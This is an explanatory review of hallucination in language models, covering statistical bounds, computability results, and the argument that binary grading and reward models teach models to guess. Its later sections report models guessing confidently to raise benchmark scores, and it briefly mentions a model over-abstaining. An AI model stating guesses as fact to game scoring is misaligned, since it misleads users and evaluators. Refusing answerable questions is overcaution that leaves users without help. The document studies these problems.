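whatever the value of *k*. Doubling this gives 1 for every question whose answer the training text leaves out. For the other questions the model can simply memorise the answer, and the misclassification rate can be zero. Twice the overall rate is therefore at least about the share of questions with missing answers, which Turing's method estimates by the singleton rate. The full theorem for arbitrary facts is that, with at least 99% probability,

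error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *N* is the number of training examples, and |*E*| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The 2 appears because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know". The term with *N* allows for an unrepresentative sample.

Suppose there are one billion training examples about birthdays and the singleton rate is 20%. Then

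- 2/|*E*| = 2/364 ≈ 0.0055
- (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* = (35 + 124.3)/31,623 ≈ 0.0050
- error rate ≥ 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0050 − δ ≈ 0.19 − δ

A base model that fits this text well will answer at least about 19% of birthday questions with a false date, even though every date in the text is correct. This lower bound is much weaker for small collections. With one million examples, the sampling term grows to 0.118 and the bound falls to about 8%.

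A better training method could hardly change the figure while keeping the model calibrated. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that memorises every answer in the training text. On other questions, it abstains at the rate found in the training text and otherwise picks a date at random. Its error rate in this example is at most about 20%.

This model also explains why a base model still hallucinates when it has the option to say "I don't know." The base model learns to abstain about as often as people do in writing. Most sentences about someone's birthday come from people who knew it, and people who don't know a stranger's birthday seldom write that down.

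The 19% figure applies when users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. If they ask more often about obscure people, a larger share of the answers will be false.

### Facts that appear more than once

The theorem gives no reason to expect a model to get Einstein's birthday wrong, because that date appears many times in the training data. It also doesn't explain mistakes in arithmetic or letter counting, where a model can learn the rule.

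The singleton bound does not explain invented references well either, though these are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala reason that academic publications are meant to be noticed, so their titles tend to appear several times, in citations, indexes and their authors' CVs. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, which he completed at Carnegie Mellon in 2001. Each chatbot invented a different title and gave the wrong year. ChatGPT dated the dissertation to 2002, DeepSeek to 2005 at Harvard, and Meta's Llama to 2007 at MIT. If the real title appeared several times in their training text, the singleton bound can't explain these answers.

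One possible cause is limited memory. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, analyse a model that has encountered a fact but stored it imprecisely. They imagine *N* questions with random answers, each one of *K* possibilities. The model learns the answers to *M* of them and has *B* bits of memory in which to store them. They proved that

error rate ≥ (*M*/*N*) × *D*(*B*/*M*) + (1 − *M*/*N*) × (1 − 1/*K*)

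where *D*(*r*) is the lowest possible share of wrong answers when the model has *r* bits for each fact. The second part of the sum covers answers the model never encountered. The first covers answers it encountered and then got wrong.

With ten possible answers, storing one fact exactly takes about 3.32 bits, so 160 bits of memory can hold 48 facts. If the model has to store 96 facts in the same space, it has 1.67 bits for each. *D* is then about 0.26, which means the model will get at least 26% of the facts wrong even though it learned from correct examples of every one.

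Wang and colleagues tested for this effect by training Qwen3-8B, Alibaba's open model, on made-up names paired with random digits. As they added facts, the model made more errors on those it had been taught. With more adjustable parameters, it could hold more facts before its errors increased. The model was limited in how much it could store rather than in how well it could reason. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) treats such memory-based accounts as complementary to those based on missing facts and the Is-It-Valid problem.

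### False statements in the training text

Real training text also contains errors, although the theorem assumes it does not. A model that learns to imitate text will imitate its mistakes, including popular misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Kalai and colleagues list this as a separate cause and expect it to raise real error rates above the theorem's lower bound. Post-training reduces some of these errors. Out-of-date text has a similar effect, because a statement that was true when written may be false when a model repeats it.

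DeepSeek-V3 probably did not copy its three wrong birthdays for Kalai from the web, since each date would have had to appear as his birthday on some web page.

### Experiments on the singleton rate

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested whether the singleton rate affects hallucination in practice. They began with bigram models, which choose each item in a sequence based only on the item before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film records that listed an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and varied the singleton rate from 0% to 100% by changing how often records repeated. As the singleton rate increased, the share of generated records that were false rose in a nearly straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

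For a calibrated model with a singleton rate of 100%, the lower bound on its hallucination rate would be close to 100%. But miscalibration rose with the singleton rate, which lowers the bound. Miao and Kearns treated the bound as a guide and did not check whether it held exactly. They also found that models with a longer context hallucinated less, so some of the bigram models' errors came from their weakness.

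The formula implies that making a model less calibrated could reduce its hallucinations. To test this, Miao and Kearns gave extra weight to some training records. Weighting 312 of 5,000 records halved hallucination in some cases. The effect disappeared when they gave every record extra weight, because this left the proportions unchanged.

They then fine-tuned four small language models on 10,000 invented biographies, each with a name, birth date, home town, college, major, job and employer. In T5-Small, a Google model, with a singleton rate of about 28%, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times in the last third of training. Hallucination fell by roughly 40%, and accuracy on direct questions held steady. Without the repeats, accuracy went on improving slowly but hallucination stayed higher. The best time to repeat examples depended on the kind of model:

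| Models | Repeats late in training | Repeats early in training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small and T5-Large | less hallucination | little or no change | little or no change |
| GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large | more hallucination | less hallucination, by 8–10% | little or no change |

Today's chatbots are closer in type to GPT-2 than to T5-Small, so the 40% reduction in T5-Small may not carry over to them. Miao and Kearns suggest that repetition makes a model overconfident about the repeated facts, so it produces them more often and has less probability left for statements it is unsure of. If so, the model makes fewer false statements by keeping to familiar subjects rather than by learning to abstain.

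These experiments support a link between singletons and hallucination, but on a small scale. The language models date from around 2019. Miao and Kearns also adjusted models that others had pretrained, whereas the theorem is about pretraining. They thank Kalai and Vempala for discussions, so the work is not a fully independent check.

### Is calibration to blame?

Even if calibration forces a model to hallucinate, giving up calibration is not enough to stop the hallucinations in Kalai and Vempala's setting. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define innovation as giving any probability to statements that are absent from the training text, and prove that a model that innovates almost certainly hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated.

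The 2024 proof assumes that true statements are rare and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Any unseen statement the model might generate is therefore almost certainly false. Most of the unseen statements it generates will probably be false, whether it spreads probability over many of them or concentrates it on a few.

One version of the 2024 bound, which rests on fewer assumptions, weakens as the training text grows and eventually no longer guarantees any hallucination. This left open the possibility that enough data would end hallucination. Das and Srivastava's bounds do not weaken in this way, so in this setting more data cannot remove hallucination from a model that still innovates.

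Their experiment provides little evidence about factual errors. They trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and asked human and AI judges whether each generated text could be a review. The share of texts that failed closely followed the share that were new. But a text that could not pass as a review is usually incoherent, which is different from a plausible falsehood.

### New truths and new falsehoods

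The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but not for science, where existing knowledge makes some untested ideas much more promising than others. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that under the original assumptions a model could hardly ever state a new truth. AI models proved new theorems in 2026, which contradicts that implication.

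Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data make plausible but do not confirm or rule out. If a statement on the frontier has a 50% chance of being true, drawing from it will produce on average one hallucination for each discovery. If the chance is 20%, it will produce four. A high singleton rate suggests that the data do not cover the whole subject, so it should accompany more discoveries as well as more hallucinations.

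They tested this by training two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's Gemma 3 12B, to propose the chemical formula of a material with given properties. They varied the singleton rate, here the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once, from 0% to 100%. They then tested the models on materials added to a public database after the models' training data ended. Both models identified more of these materials as the singleton rate rose. A similar test on edits to DNA sequences gave the same result.

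To measure hallucination too, the researchers used materials that gpt-oss-20b had not been trained on, from the same version of the database as its training examples. Discoveries and wrong formulas both increased with the singleton rate. Some formulas scored as wrong may describe materials that would work, because only an exact match with the database counted as a discovery.

When the researchers trained the model on the same data three or five times, it became less calibrated at high singleton rates, and discoveries no longer rose. Miao and Kearns propose repeating examples to reduce false statements, but this result suggests that repetition may also suppress some truths in a field where many are undiscovered.

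### Whether this is about intelligence

When an arbitrary fact is missing from the training data, even the most intelligent reasoner can only guess or abstain. Kalai and Vempala write that even an ideal, superintelligent model should be expected to hallucinate if its goal is to predict text accurately.

Better language skills can increase hallucination, because a model has to be fairly capable before it can invent a convincing biography. Older trigram models had much the same training objective as modern ones, but they mostly produced gibberish, which is not plausible enough to count as hallucination.

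The general theorem supports the structural view less than the birthday example suggests. It links errors in writing to errors in classification, and a model can classify badly either because the data contain no pattern or because the model is too weak to find it. Intelligence is irrelevant only in the first case. A false answer about something the training text states repeatedly could still reflect a limited model. Nobody outside the AI companies can work out how today's hallucinations divide between these causes, because outsiders don't have access to the training data.

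A defender of the capability view might reply that the question is why a base model does not abstain. The theorem's explanation is that abstaining more often than the training text does would make the model a worse predictor. The model may still have the information it needs to abstain. If it gives every date a probability of about 1/365 for Kalai's birthday, but nearly all the probability to one date for Einstein's, the difference shows which answer is a guess. But pretraining does not reward the model for putting that difference into words.

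However, limited memory could blur this difference. According to *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026), a model that makes the best use of limited memory for random facts will give some falsehoods the same high confidence as the facts it has stored. The model would then have no usable sign that those answers were wrong, and no confidence threshold could remove them without also removing every fact.

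## Whether hallucination is mathematically unavoidable

The strong form of the structural view is that every language model must hallucinate, however its developers train it. The bounds based on missing facts do not prove this, because they apply only to base models that match their training text.

"Unavoidable" can mean that every model must fail to answer some questions correctly, that every model must state some falsehoods as fact, or that models must state falsehoods about as often as they do now. There are sound proofs that no model can answer everything correctly, but they give much less support to the other two claims.

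### The diagonal argument

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue for the strong form of the claim using the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They define a "formal world" in which every question has exactly one correct output, given by a function *f*. They define a language model as any computer program that always finishes and returns an output. The model hallucinates if, at every stage of training, its output differs from *f* on at least one question.

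Suppose that someone numbers all the models and all the questions, and that every answer is a whole number. The first four models might answer the first four questions like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Model 2 | 5 | **7** | 3 | 1 |
| Model 3 | 4 | 8 | **2** | 6 |
| Model 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 | **1** |
| Right answer | 5 | 8 | 3 | 2 |

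The right answer to each question is the number on the diagonal plus 1. Model 1 answers 4 to Question 1, so the right answer is 5. Model 2 gets Questions 1 and 3 right but fails on Question 2, where the right answer is 1 more than its own. If the table continues in this way forever, every model on the list gets at least one question wrong.

More training doesn't help, because the list has a separate row for each stage of each model's training. The list can include every program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the program's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. According to Xu and colleagues, this covers all existing language models.

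A single error would hardly matter, so they also prove a stronger version. In this version, the right answer to Question n is 1 more than the largest answer that Models 1 to n give to it. The right answers in the table then become 5, 8, 4 and 10. Model 1 is wrong on every question, Model 2 is wrong from Question 2 onwards, and so on, so every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

### What the diagonal argument leaves open

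This proof defines the right answers to contradict the models' answers, rather than to state facts about anything. A program outside the list could compute them by running the listed models and adding 1, so the questions are not beyond computers in general.

Xu and colleagues infer that real models must hallucinate because the formal world is part of the real one. This inference is weak. They show that a model that answers unseen questions "will hallucinate in some formal world", meaning that it would give wrong answers under some possible set of right answers, but the real set may be a different one.

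Their definition of hallucination is also broader than the usual one. If the right answer is 5, "I don't know" counts as a hallucination because it differs from 5. Elsewhere in the paper, they accept that a model doesn't hallucinate if it never answers, and they limit their conclusion to models that eventually answer some question outside their training data.

Some real tasks exceed what models can compute. One example is listing every string of *n* letters from a two-letter alphabet. There are 2ⁿ such strings, over a million when *n* is 20, and no polynomial-time model can list them all for every *n*. But a model can answer that the list is too long to write out.

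For some other kinds of question, no program can answer every case correctly. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) uses this to prove that a model that always answers yes or no must be wrong on infinitely many of these questions. If it were wrong on only finitely many, a programmer could store the correct answers to those in a table and use the model for the rest. The table and the model together would then answer every such question correctly, which Turing proved impossible.

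Programmers do ask chatbots whether a loop will end, so this limit is less artificial than the diagonal one. However, the proof allows only "yes" and "no" as answers. Kalai and colleagues treat "I don't know" as a valid response in a similar case, where someone asks a model to decrypt a message that no practical computation could decrypt.

### An invented language

Other theorems concern learning from examples, which is closer to what language models do. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a learner that receives valid strings from an unknown language, one at a time. It has a list of candidate languages, and after each example it must produce a valid string that it has not yet been given. Nobody tells it whether its strings are valid. It succeeds if, after some point, it makes no more errors.

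Suppose every word in an invented language repeats either "ba" or "do". All the ba-words are valid, but the learner doesn't know how long a do-word can be. Language 0 has no do-words, Language 1 has only the do-word "do", Language 2 has "do" and "dodo", and so on. Another candidate, the unlimited language, allows do-words of any length.

A cautious learner can produce ba-words forever without an error. Once it has heard "dodododo", it can safely add the shorter do-words too, but it cannot tell whether "dododododo" is valid. If it avoids longer do-words and do-words have no length limit, it misses infinitely many valid words. If it uses them and the limit is four syllables, it produces invalid ones.

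More examples do not solve the problem. Suppose some learner always ended up with exactly the right range of words, whatever the language. A teacher could give it examples from Language 0 until its range matched Language 0, then add "do" and continue until its range matched Language 1, and so on without end. Every word of the unlimited language would eventually come up, so that would be the language being taught. But the learner's range would keep matching one limited language after another, so it would never settle on the right one, contrary to the assumption.

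Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a learner can always eventually stop making errors if the candidate languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Their learner may do this by limiting its output to an ever narrower part of the language. They asked whether this loss of breadth was necessary.

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) showed that, for most interesting lists of candidate languages, no learner from a large class can cover the whole language without producing invalid strings. The class includes systems that write one token at a time, as chatbots do. The paper calls a failure to cover the whole language "mode collapse". Its extreme example is a model that never hallucinates because its only output is "I am a language model".

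This result depends on the learner getting only valid examples, which is roughly the situation in pretraining. If the teacher also marks some words as invalid, the learner can assume there is no limit until the teacher rejects a do-word, and then work out the limit. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that a learner with such negative examples can achieve full coverage without errors for every list of candidates that can be numbered. They take this to suggest that feedback in post-training can reduce hallucination without narrowing a model's output.

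### How much coverage a learner must give up

Covering the whole language is a demanding standard. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) instead measures the share of the language that a learner produces over time. By one such measure, which averages over the strings in a fixed order, a learner can stop making errors and still be guaranteed to cover half of the language. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) gives this guarantee for every countable list of candidate languages.

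A learner that knew the language from the start could not guarantee covering more than half of it either. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) explains that the teacher can give the other half first, and that strings the teacher has already given do not count. By this measure, avoiding errors does not reduce the coverage the learner can guarantee.

A model might produce half of all valid text overall but almost nothing on some subjects. Kleinberg and Wei therefore require coverage in every sufficiently large region of the language. For some lists of candidate languages, a learner that eventually stops making errors can't guarantee any such coverage. If strings vary along two or more dimensions, the learner that does best for one possible language may have to do worse for another. Its designer then has to choose which language to favour.

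In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) asked how often a learner must make errors. If the candidate languages can be numbered, the learner need make only finitely many. Some collections of languages are too large to number, and these can force a minimum error rate, which can be any rate above zero depending on the collection. But all languages describable in a finite text can be numbered, so these forced rates arise only when the candidates include languages that nobody could describe, and they don't estimate how often a chatbot must be wrong.

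### A database and a calculator

The learners in these theorems must produce a string at every step, whereas a chatbot can abstain. Kalai and colleagues accept that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real-world questions are unanswerable, but they deny that hallucination is inevitable.

Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample. Their system has a fixed database of questions and answers, including the chemical symbol for gold, and a calculator for sums like 3 + 8. It answers "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates as long as the database is right.

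The diagonal argument shows that this system hallucinates only if we suppose that 3 + 8 is not 11 or count "I don't know" as a hallucination. Xu and colleagues say that their theorem for individual models doesn't apply to systems that use external databases, because these systems receive information about the right answers beyond their training examples. The counterexample is therefore consistent with their theorem, but it refutes the claim that every question-answering system must hallucinate.

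Such a system lacks most of what makes a chatbot useful. It could not recognise an unfamiliar wording of a question, combine two facts or summarise a document. People would have to check every entry and update it when the facts changed. The system would also predict ordinary text very poorly, which is why the bounds on base models do not apply to it. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

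Better engineering could recover some of this usefulness, but not all of it. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, considers systems that can answer "yes", "no" or "abstain", and counts only a wrong "yes" or "no" as a hallucination. In arithmetic with addition and multiplication, the standard axioms prove some statements, disprove others and leave the rest unsettled. No program can say "yes" to everything provable, "no" to everything disprovable, and abstain on the rest.

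No program that always responds can answer every mathematical question that has a provable answer and abstain on all the others. A program could search through all possible proofs and would eventually find every provable answer, but it would search forever on a question that has none. If it stops searching after some time, it will miss some answers it would have found later. A system that never hallucinates must therefore abstain on some questions that have provable answers. This limit does not apply to simpler subjects, such as arithmetic with addition alone, where a program can in principle answer every question.

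Imamura notes that the theorem is a worst-case result and does not estimate how often real systems hallucinate.

### Errors that almost never come up

A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still almost never make an error in use. Suppose people ask Question 1 half of the time, Question 2 a quarter of the time, Question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. If a model gets the first 20 questions right and every later one wrong, it will make an error only once in 2²⁰ times, or about once in a million.

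Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, first strengthened the diagonal result by showing that there is a single set of right answers for which every possible language model errs on infinitely many questions. They then proved that, whatever the right answers are, including that set, enough good training data can bring the probability of an error arbitrarily close to zero.

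Their proof uses a "rote memoriser", a program that stores each training question with its answer and returns a blank for any other question. Every training answer must be right, and questions must come up in training as often as they do in use. The amount of data required grows exponentially with the length of the questions. For questions of up to 20 characters, written with 26 letters and a space, the formula gives more than 10³⁰ examples. Real training text is far less complete than this, and the singleton bound assumes such incomplete data.

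Suzuki and colleagues use the memoriser, which they do not suggest anyone build, to argue that if hallucination is a problem in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm and not the limit established by the diagonal argument. Their argument is convincing for questions that arise in ordinary use. It is less reassuring if someone deliberately looks for questions that a model gets wrong, because those questions are then no longer rare.

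The memoriser is also very similar to the database of Kalai and colleagues. Suzuki and colleagues count a blank as a hallucination unless it is an acceptable answer. Under the usual definition, a blank is an abstention, so the memoriser never hallucinates, however little data it has. More data only lets it answer more questions.

### Whether present rates are unavoidable

A useful chatbot will probably make some confident errors, for a reason that has little to do with these theorems. If it answered only when it was certain, it would be almost as limited as the database. Suppose it is well calibrated and answers whenever it is at least 99% confident. Up to one in a hundred of those answers will be wrong, and each wrong answer is a hallucination unless the chatbot mentions its doubt. Its developers can reduce the number by raising the threshold, but it will then abstain more often, and the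 theorems don't determine where the threshold should be.

Mohsin and colleagues argue more broadly that hallucination is an intrinsic property of probabilistic language models, due to the combined effect of mathematical limits, flawed data, tests that reward confident guessing, and a trade-off between creativity and accuracy. But people can change some of these sources more than others. Test designers can change the scoring, but no training method will let a model determine, for every program, whether it stops. Mohsin and colleagues do not estimate how many of today's errors come from each source, so their argument doesn't show that present rates are unavoidable.

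Comparisons between models suggest that hallucinations are not unavoidable. On *KGHaluBench*, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave correct descriptions for 38.8% of the questions, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama abstained far more often. Models can also abstain too often, as GPT-5-Mini did when it declined to answer about half of the questions on the same test.

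## The view that tests and rewards teach models to guess

To explain differences like the one between Llama and Gemma, people who hold the incentive view look at what happens after pretraining, when developers grade models' answers and compare the scores.

The usual comparison is with school exams. In his Astral Codex Ten essay of March 2026, Scott Alexander recalls filling in bubble C on multiple-choice tests whenever he didn't know the answer, which probably earned him a few extra points. But he never wrote "Thomas Edison" for every American inventor he didn't know, though he puts the chance of being right at 10%. He also never answered "John Smith" when a question asked for a name, which had about a one in 10,000 chance of being right. He would have lost no marks for those guesses, but he would have felt foolish. Alexander's explanation of hallucination is that language models also gain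 from guessing but lack the shame that held him back.

Kalai and colleagues draw the same comparison. Alexander says post-training reduces guessing, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it also preserves the habit, and may even strengthen it, because of how developers score the results.

### Why abstaining never pays

Under binary grading, only a right answer earns a point. Suppose a model lists every plausible response to a question. At least one of them is right, so the model cannot consistently give all of them zero chance of being right. Take the response with the highest chance and call that chance *p*. Its expected score is

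*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

which is more than zero, while an abstention scores exactly zero. The best response is therefore never an abstention, however little the model knows.

For a stranger's birthday, *p* may be only 1/365. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that always guessed a date would score about 10 points on average, while one that always answered "I don't know" would score none. Binary grading also gives no credit for leaving out a doubtful detail or asking the user what they meant.

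The same arithmetic applies when the grader supplies the reward in reinforcement learning. If a model answers a question with probability *a* and is right with probability *p* when it answers, its expected reward is *a* × *p*. Answering more often raises the reward whenever *p* is above zero, but the increase is proportional to *p*. The incentive to answer is therefore about 180 times stronger on a question where the model has an even chance of being right than on a stranger's birthday. Invented birthdays probably earn models very little reward directly. If rewards cause them, models must have learned to guess on questions with better odds and carried the habit over.

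The proof establishes what the best strategy is, not that any real model has learned it.

### What accuracy hides

OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues use them in the company's summary of their work to show how an accuracy score can conceal guessing:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
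| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstentions | 52% | 1% |
| Net score | −4 | −51 |

A leaderboard that ranked models by accuracy would put o4-mini, the older model, slightly ahead. In its summary, OpenAI calls the share of wrong answers the hallucination rate. Under the AA-Omniscience definition, the rates would instead be 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 99% for o4-mini.

Out of every 100 questions, o4-mini answered 51 more than gpt-5-thinking-mini, getting 2 more right and 49 more wrong. Deducting more than 2/49 of a point (about 0.04) for each wrong answer would therefore put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead.

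The two models differ in more than their willingness to guess, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of guessing on accuracy. It also doesn't show that accuracy tests caused o4-mini's tendency to guess. In one respect it counts against the incentive view, because OpenAI built a model that abstained on half the questions when most leaderboards gave no credit for abstaining.

### Ten influential benchmarks

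To find out how common binary grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks. They took eight from two well-known leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, and added SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, which had also become influential.

| Benchmark | Task | Binary grading | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Advanced science questions | Yes | None |
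| MMLU-Pro | Questions from many academic subjects | Yes | None |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | Yes | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | Yes | None |
| WildBench | Requests from real users | No | Partial |
| BBH | Varied hard problems | Yes | None |
| MATH, level 5 | Competition mathematics | Yes | None |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | Yes | None |
| SWE-bench | Repairing real software | Yes | None |
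| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in dozens of fields | Yes | None |

Nine of the ten benchmarks use binary grading and give no credit for "I don't know". WildBench, the exception, may still favour a guess. It uses language models to mark responses out of 10. They are told to give 5 or 6 to a fair response that has problems such as hallucinations, and 3 or 4 to one that does not help the user in a meaningful way. An "I don't know" could easily score 3 or 4.

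Some graders also make mistakes that favor guessing. Several of these tests use a language model to judge whether an answer matches the official one, and these judges sometimes accept long answers that are wrong. If a judge accepts one wrong answer in ten, a guess with a 30% chance of being right has a 37% chance of earning the point.

The survey covers prominent tests and is not a random sample. The full HELM collection contains hundreds of tests, and in some of them "I don't know" is the right answer. In one, the model reads about a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and has to answer who probably planted the bomb. The figure of nine in ten also includes tests that have little to do with factual guessing, such as IFEval, where a task might be to write a summary of more than 300 words without commas. A model has little reason to answer "I don't know" to a task like that. The criticism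 applies most directly to tests of knowledge, such as GPQA, MMLU-Pro and half or more of Humanity's Last Exam.

### Confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence target *t*. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has a chance *p* of being right, answering has an expected score of

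*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. Setting *t* at zero removes the penalty and brings back binary grading.

Consider a model that is 30% sure of one answer and 80% sure of another:

| Target *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 30% | Expected score at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
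| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

Under binary grading, the 30% guess scores 0.3 points on average. At a confidence target of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so the guess averages 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 and the model should abstain. The September 2025 text gives the penalty as 2, which is a misprint, since 0.75/0.25 is 3. With a penalty of 2, the model should answer whenever its confidence is above two-thirds.

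Penalties for wrong answers are not new. India's JEE and NEET entrance exams use or have used them, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. On a question with five options, deducting a quarter of a point for a wrong answer gives a blind guess an expected score of zero (0.2 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0). Earlier hallucination research also used penalties, but mostly without telling the model. As the last column of the table shows, a model that is 80% sure should answer if the penalty is 1 and abstain if it is 9, so it needs to be told the penalty to choose reliably. If the confidence target is hidden, the ranking of models depends on the test designer's private choice of target. Stating the target allows a single model to be the best at every target, by answering only when its confidence exceeds that target. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, and an auditor can check for it by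 comparing a model's right and wrong answers at several targets.

A test can create the same incentive by giving credit for abstaining. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) includes a version in which a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns 0. These are the scores for a target of 0.75, multiplied by 0.25 and then raised by 0.75, which leaves the break-even point unchanged. *I-CALM* (2026) both penalizes wrong answers and gives credit for abstaining, with 1 point for a right answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only if *p* − (1 − *p*) is more than 0.4, so *p* must be above 70%.

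The rule has two limitations. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) applied a target of 0.9 to problems that included some with no solution. A model scored zero whether it correctly recognised a flawed problem or gave up on a sound one, so the scoring rewarded abstaining but not identifying the flaw. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) also points out that an incentive to answer above a threshold does not ensure that a model can accurately estimate its chance of being right.

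The 2026 version of the paper in Nature adds experiments, which the 2025 text lacked. According to the notes accompanying the code, *Reproducing the experiments*, the researchers tested four leading models on all of SimpleQA with different instructions about abstaining. Such an experiment can show how far models adapt to a stated rule, but it can't show that ordinary benchmarks taught them to guess, because it doesn't change their training.

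### Why one more hallucination test would not be enough

Researchers have built many tests that penalise hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues think adding more will change little while the main benchmarks stay the same. They contrast hallucination with a smaller fault, the tendency of some models to begin too many replies with "Certainly". One test is enough to correct that because dropping the word doesn't lower a model's score on anything else, whereas declining to answer lowers its score on every test with binary grading.

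Suppose a developer averages ten tests of 100 questions each, nine with binary grading and one that uses the net score. On each test, the model is unsure about ten questions and would get two of them right by guessing. If it abstains on all ten, it loses 2 points on each of the nine binary tests. On the remaining test it gains 6, because guessing would have brought 2 right answers and 8 wrong ones. Its average changes by

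(9 × −2 + 6)/10 = −1.2

so the more honest model looks worse overall. This is why Kalai and colleagues want confidence targets inside the established tests, including SWE-bench, where a model that is unsure of its repair could say so.

### Raters and reward models

Some reward comes from human preferences rather than tests with an answer key. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict which one people will prefer. They then train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (2026), an explainer for general readers, lists human preferences alongside test scores as a possible reason models keep answering when they don't know.

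A simple model shows how this could happen even if every rater values the truth. Assume that raters always prefer a right answer to "I don't know", and prefer a wrong answer to "I don't know" only when they fail to notice that it is wrong. If they miss a share *m* of wrong answers, a guess with a chance *p* of being right beats the abstention with probability

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *m*

If raters catch every wrong answer, a guess with a 30% chance of being right beats "I don't know" only 30% of the time, so the reward model learns to score "I don't know" higher. The guess wins more often than not once raters miss more than about 29% of wrong answers. If they miss half, it wins 65% of the time, and any guess with some chance of being right is favoured over "I don't know".

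Raters probably miss more errors on obscure subjects. Someone can recognise a popular conspiracy theory without looking anything up, but a wrong date such as "15 June" looks as plausible as the right one. This would fit Kalai and colleagues' claim that human feedback has reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But the sums don't show how often real raters miss errors, or how much of today's hallucination comes from their choices. The case for the incentive view is weaker here than for tests with binary grading, where the scoring rule is public.

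### Does training leave wrong guesses unpunished?

Alexander writes that during training "guessing incorrectly isn't punished". This is wrong for pretraining, because the cross-entropy loss heavily penalises confidence in the wrong continuation.

When a sentence is about to give a stranger's birthday and every date is equally likely, a model that spreads its probability evenly over the 365 dates has a loss of ln 365, or about 5.9. A model that puts 90% on 15 June and divides the rest evenly among the other dates has an average loss of about 8.2. Pretraining therefore moves the second model towards the first. In Alexander's own description of the process, each wrong prediction leads to a small correction.

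But even a model that spreads its probability evenly across possible dates will state one as fact, because the loss penalises misplaced probability, not naming a date. The objection therefore corrects Alexander's essay but does not weaken the argument of Kalai and colleagues, who blame binary grading for what happens after pretraining. Even if a base model began post-training with fairly accurate probabilities for its answers, binary rewards would give it no incentive to report them.

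### From the leaderboard to the model

Another objection is that leaderboards do not train models. Developers usually keep benchmark questions out of the training data, so a model receives no reward in training for guessing on a benchmark such as GPQA. Kalai and colleagues concede in OpenAI's summary that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations", but they claim that scoreboards based on accuracy motivate developers to build models that guess.

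Tests that reward guessing could influence a model in two ways. Developers try many versions of a model and many training methods, and if they keep whichever scores best, they will tend to keep the ones that guess. They may also use right-or-wrong grading for the practice questions in reinforcement learning, because it is simple to automate and matches the tests they want their models to do well on. Training would then reward the model directly for guessing, using a grading method chosen partly to suit the leaderboard.

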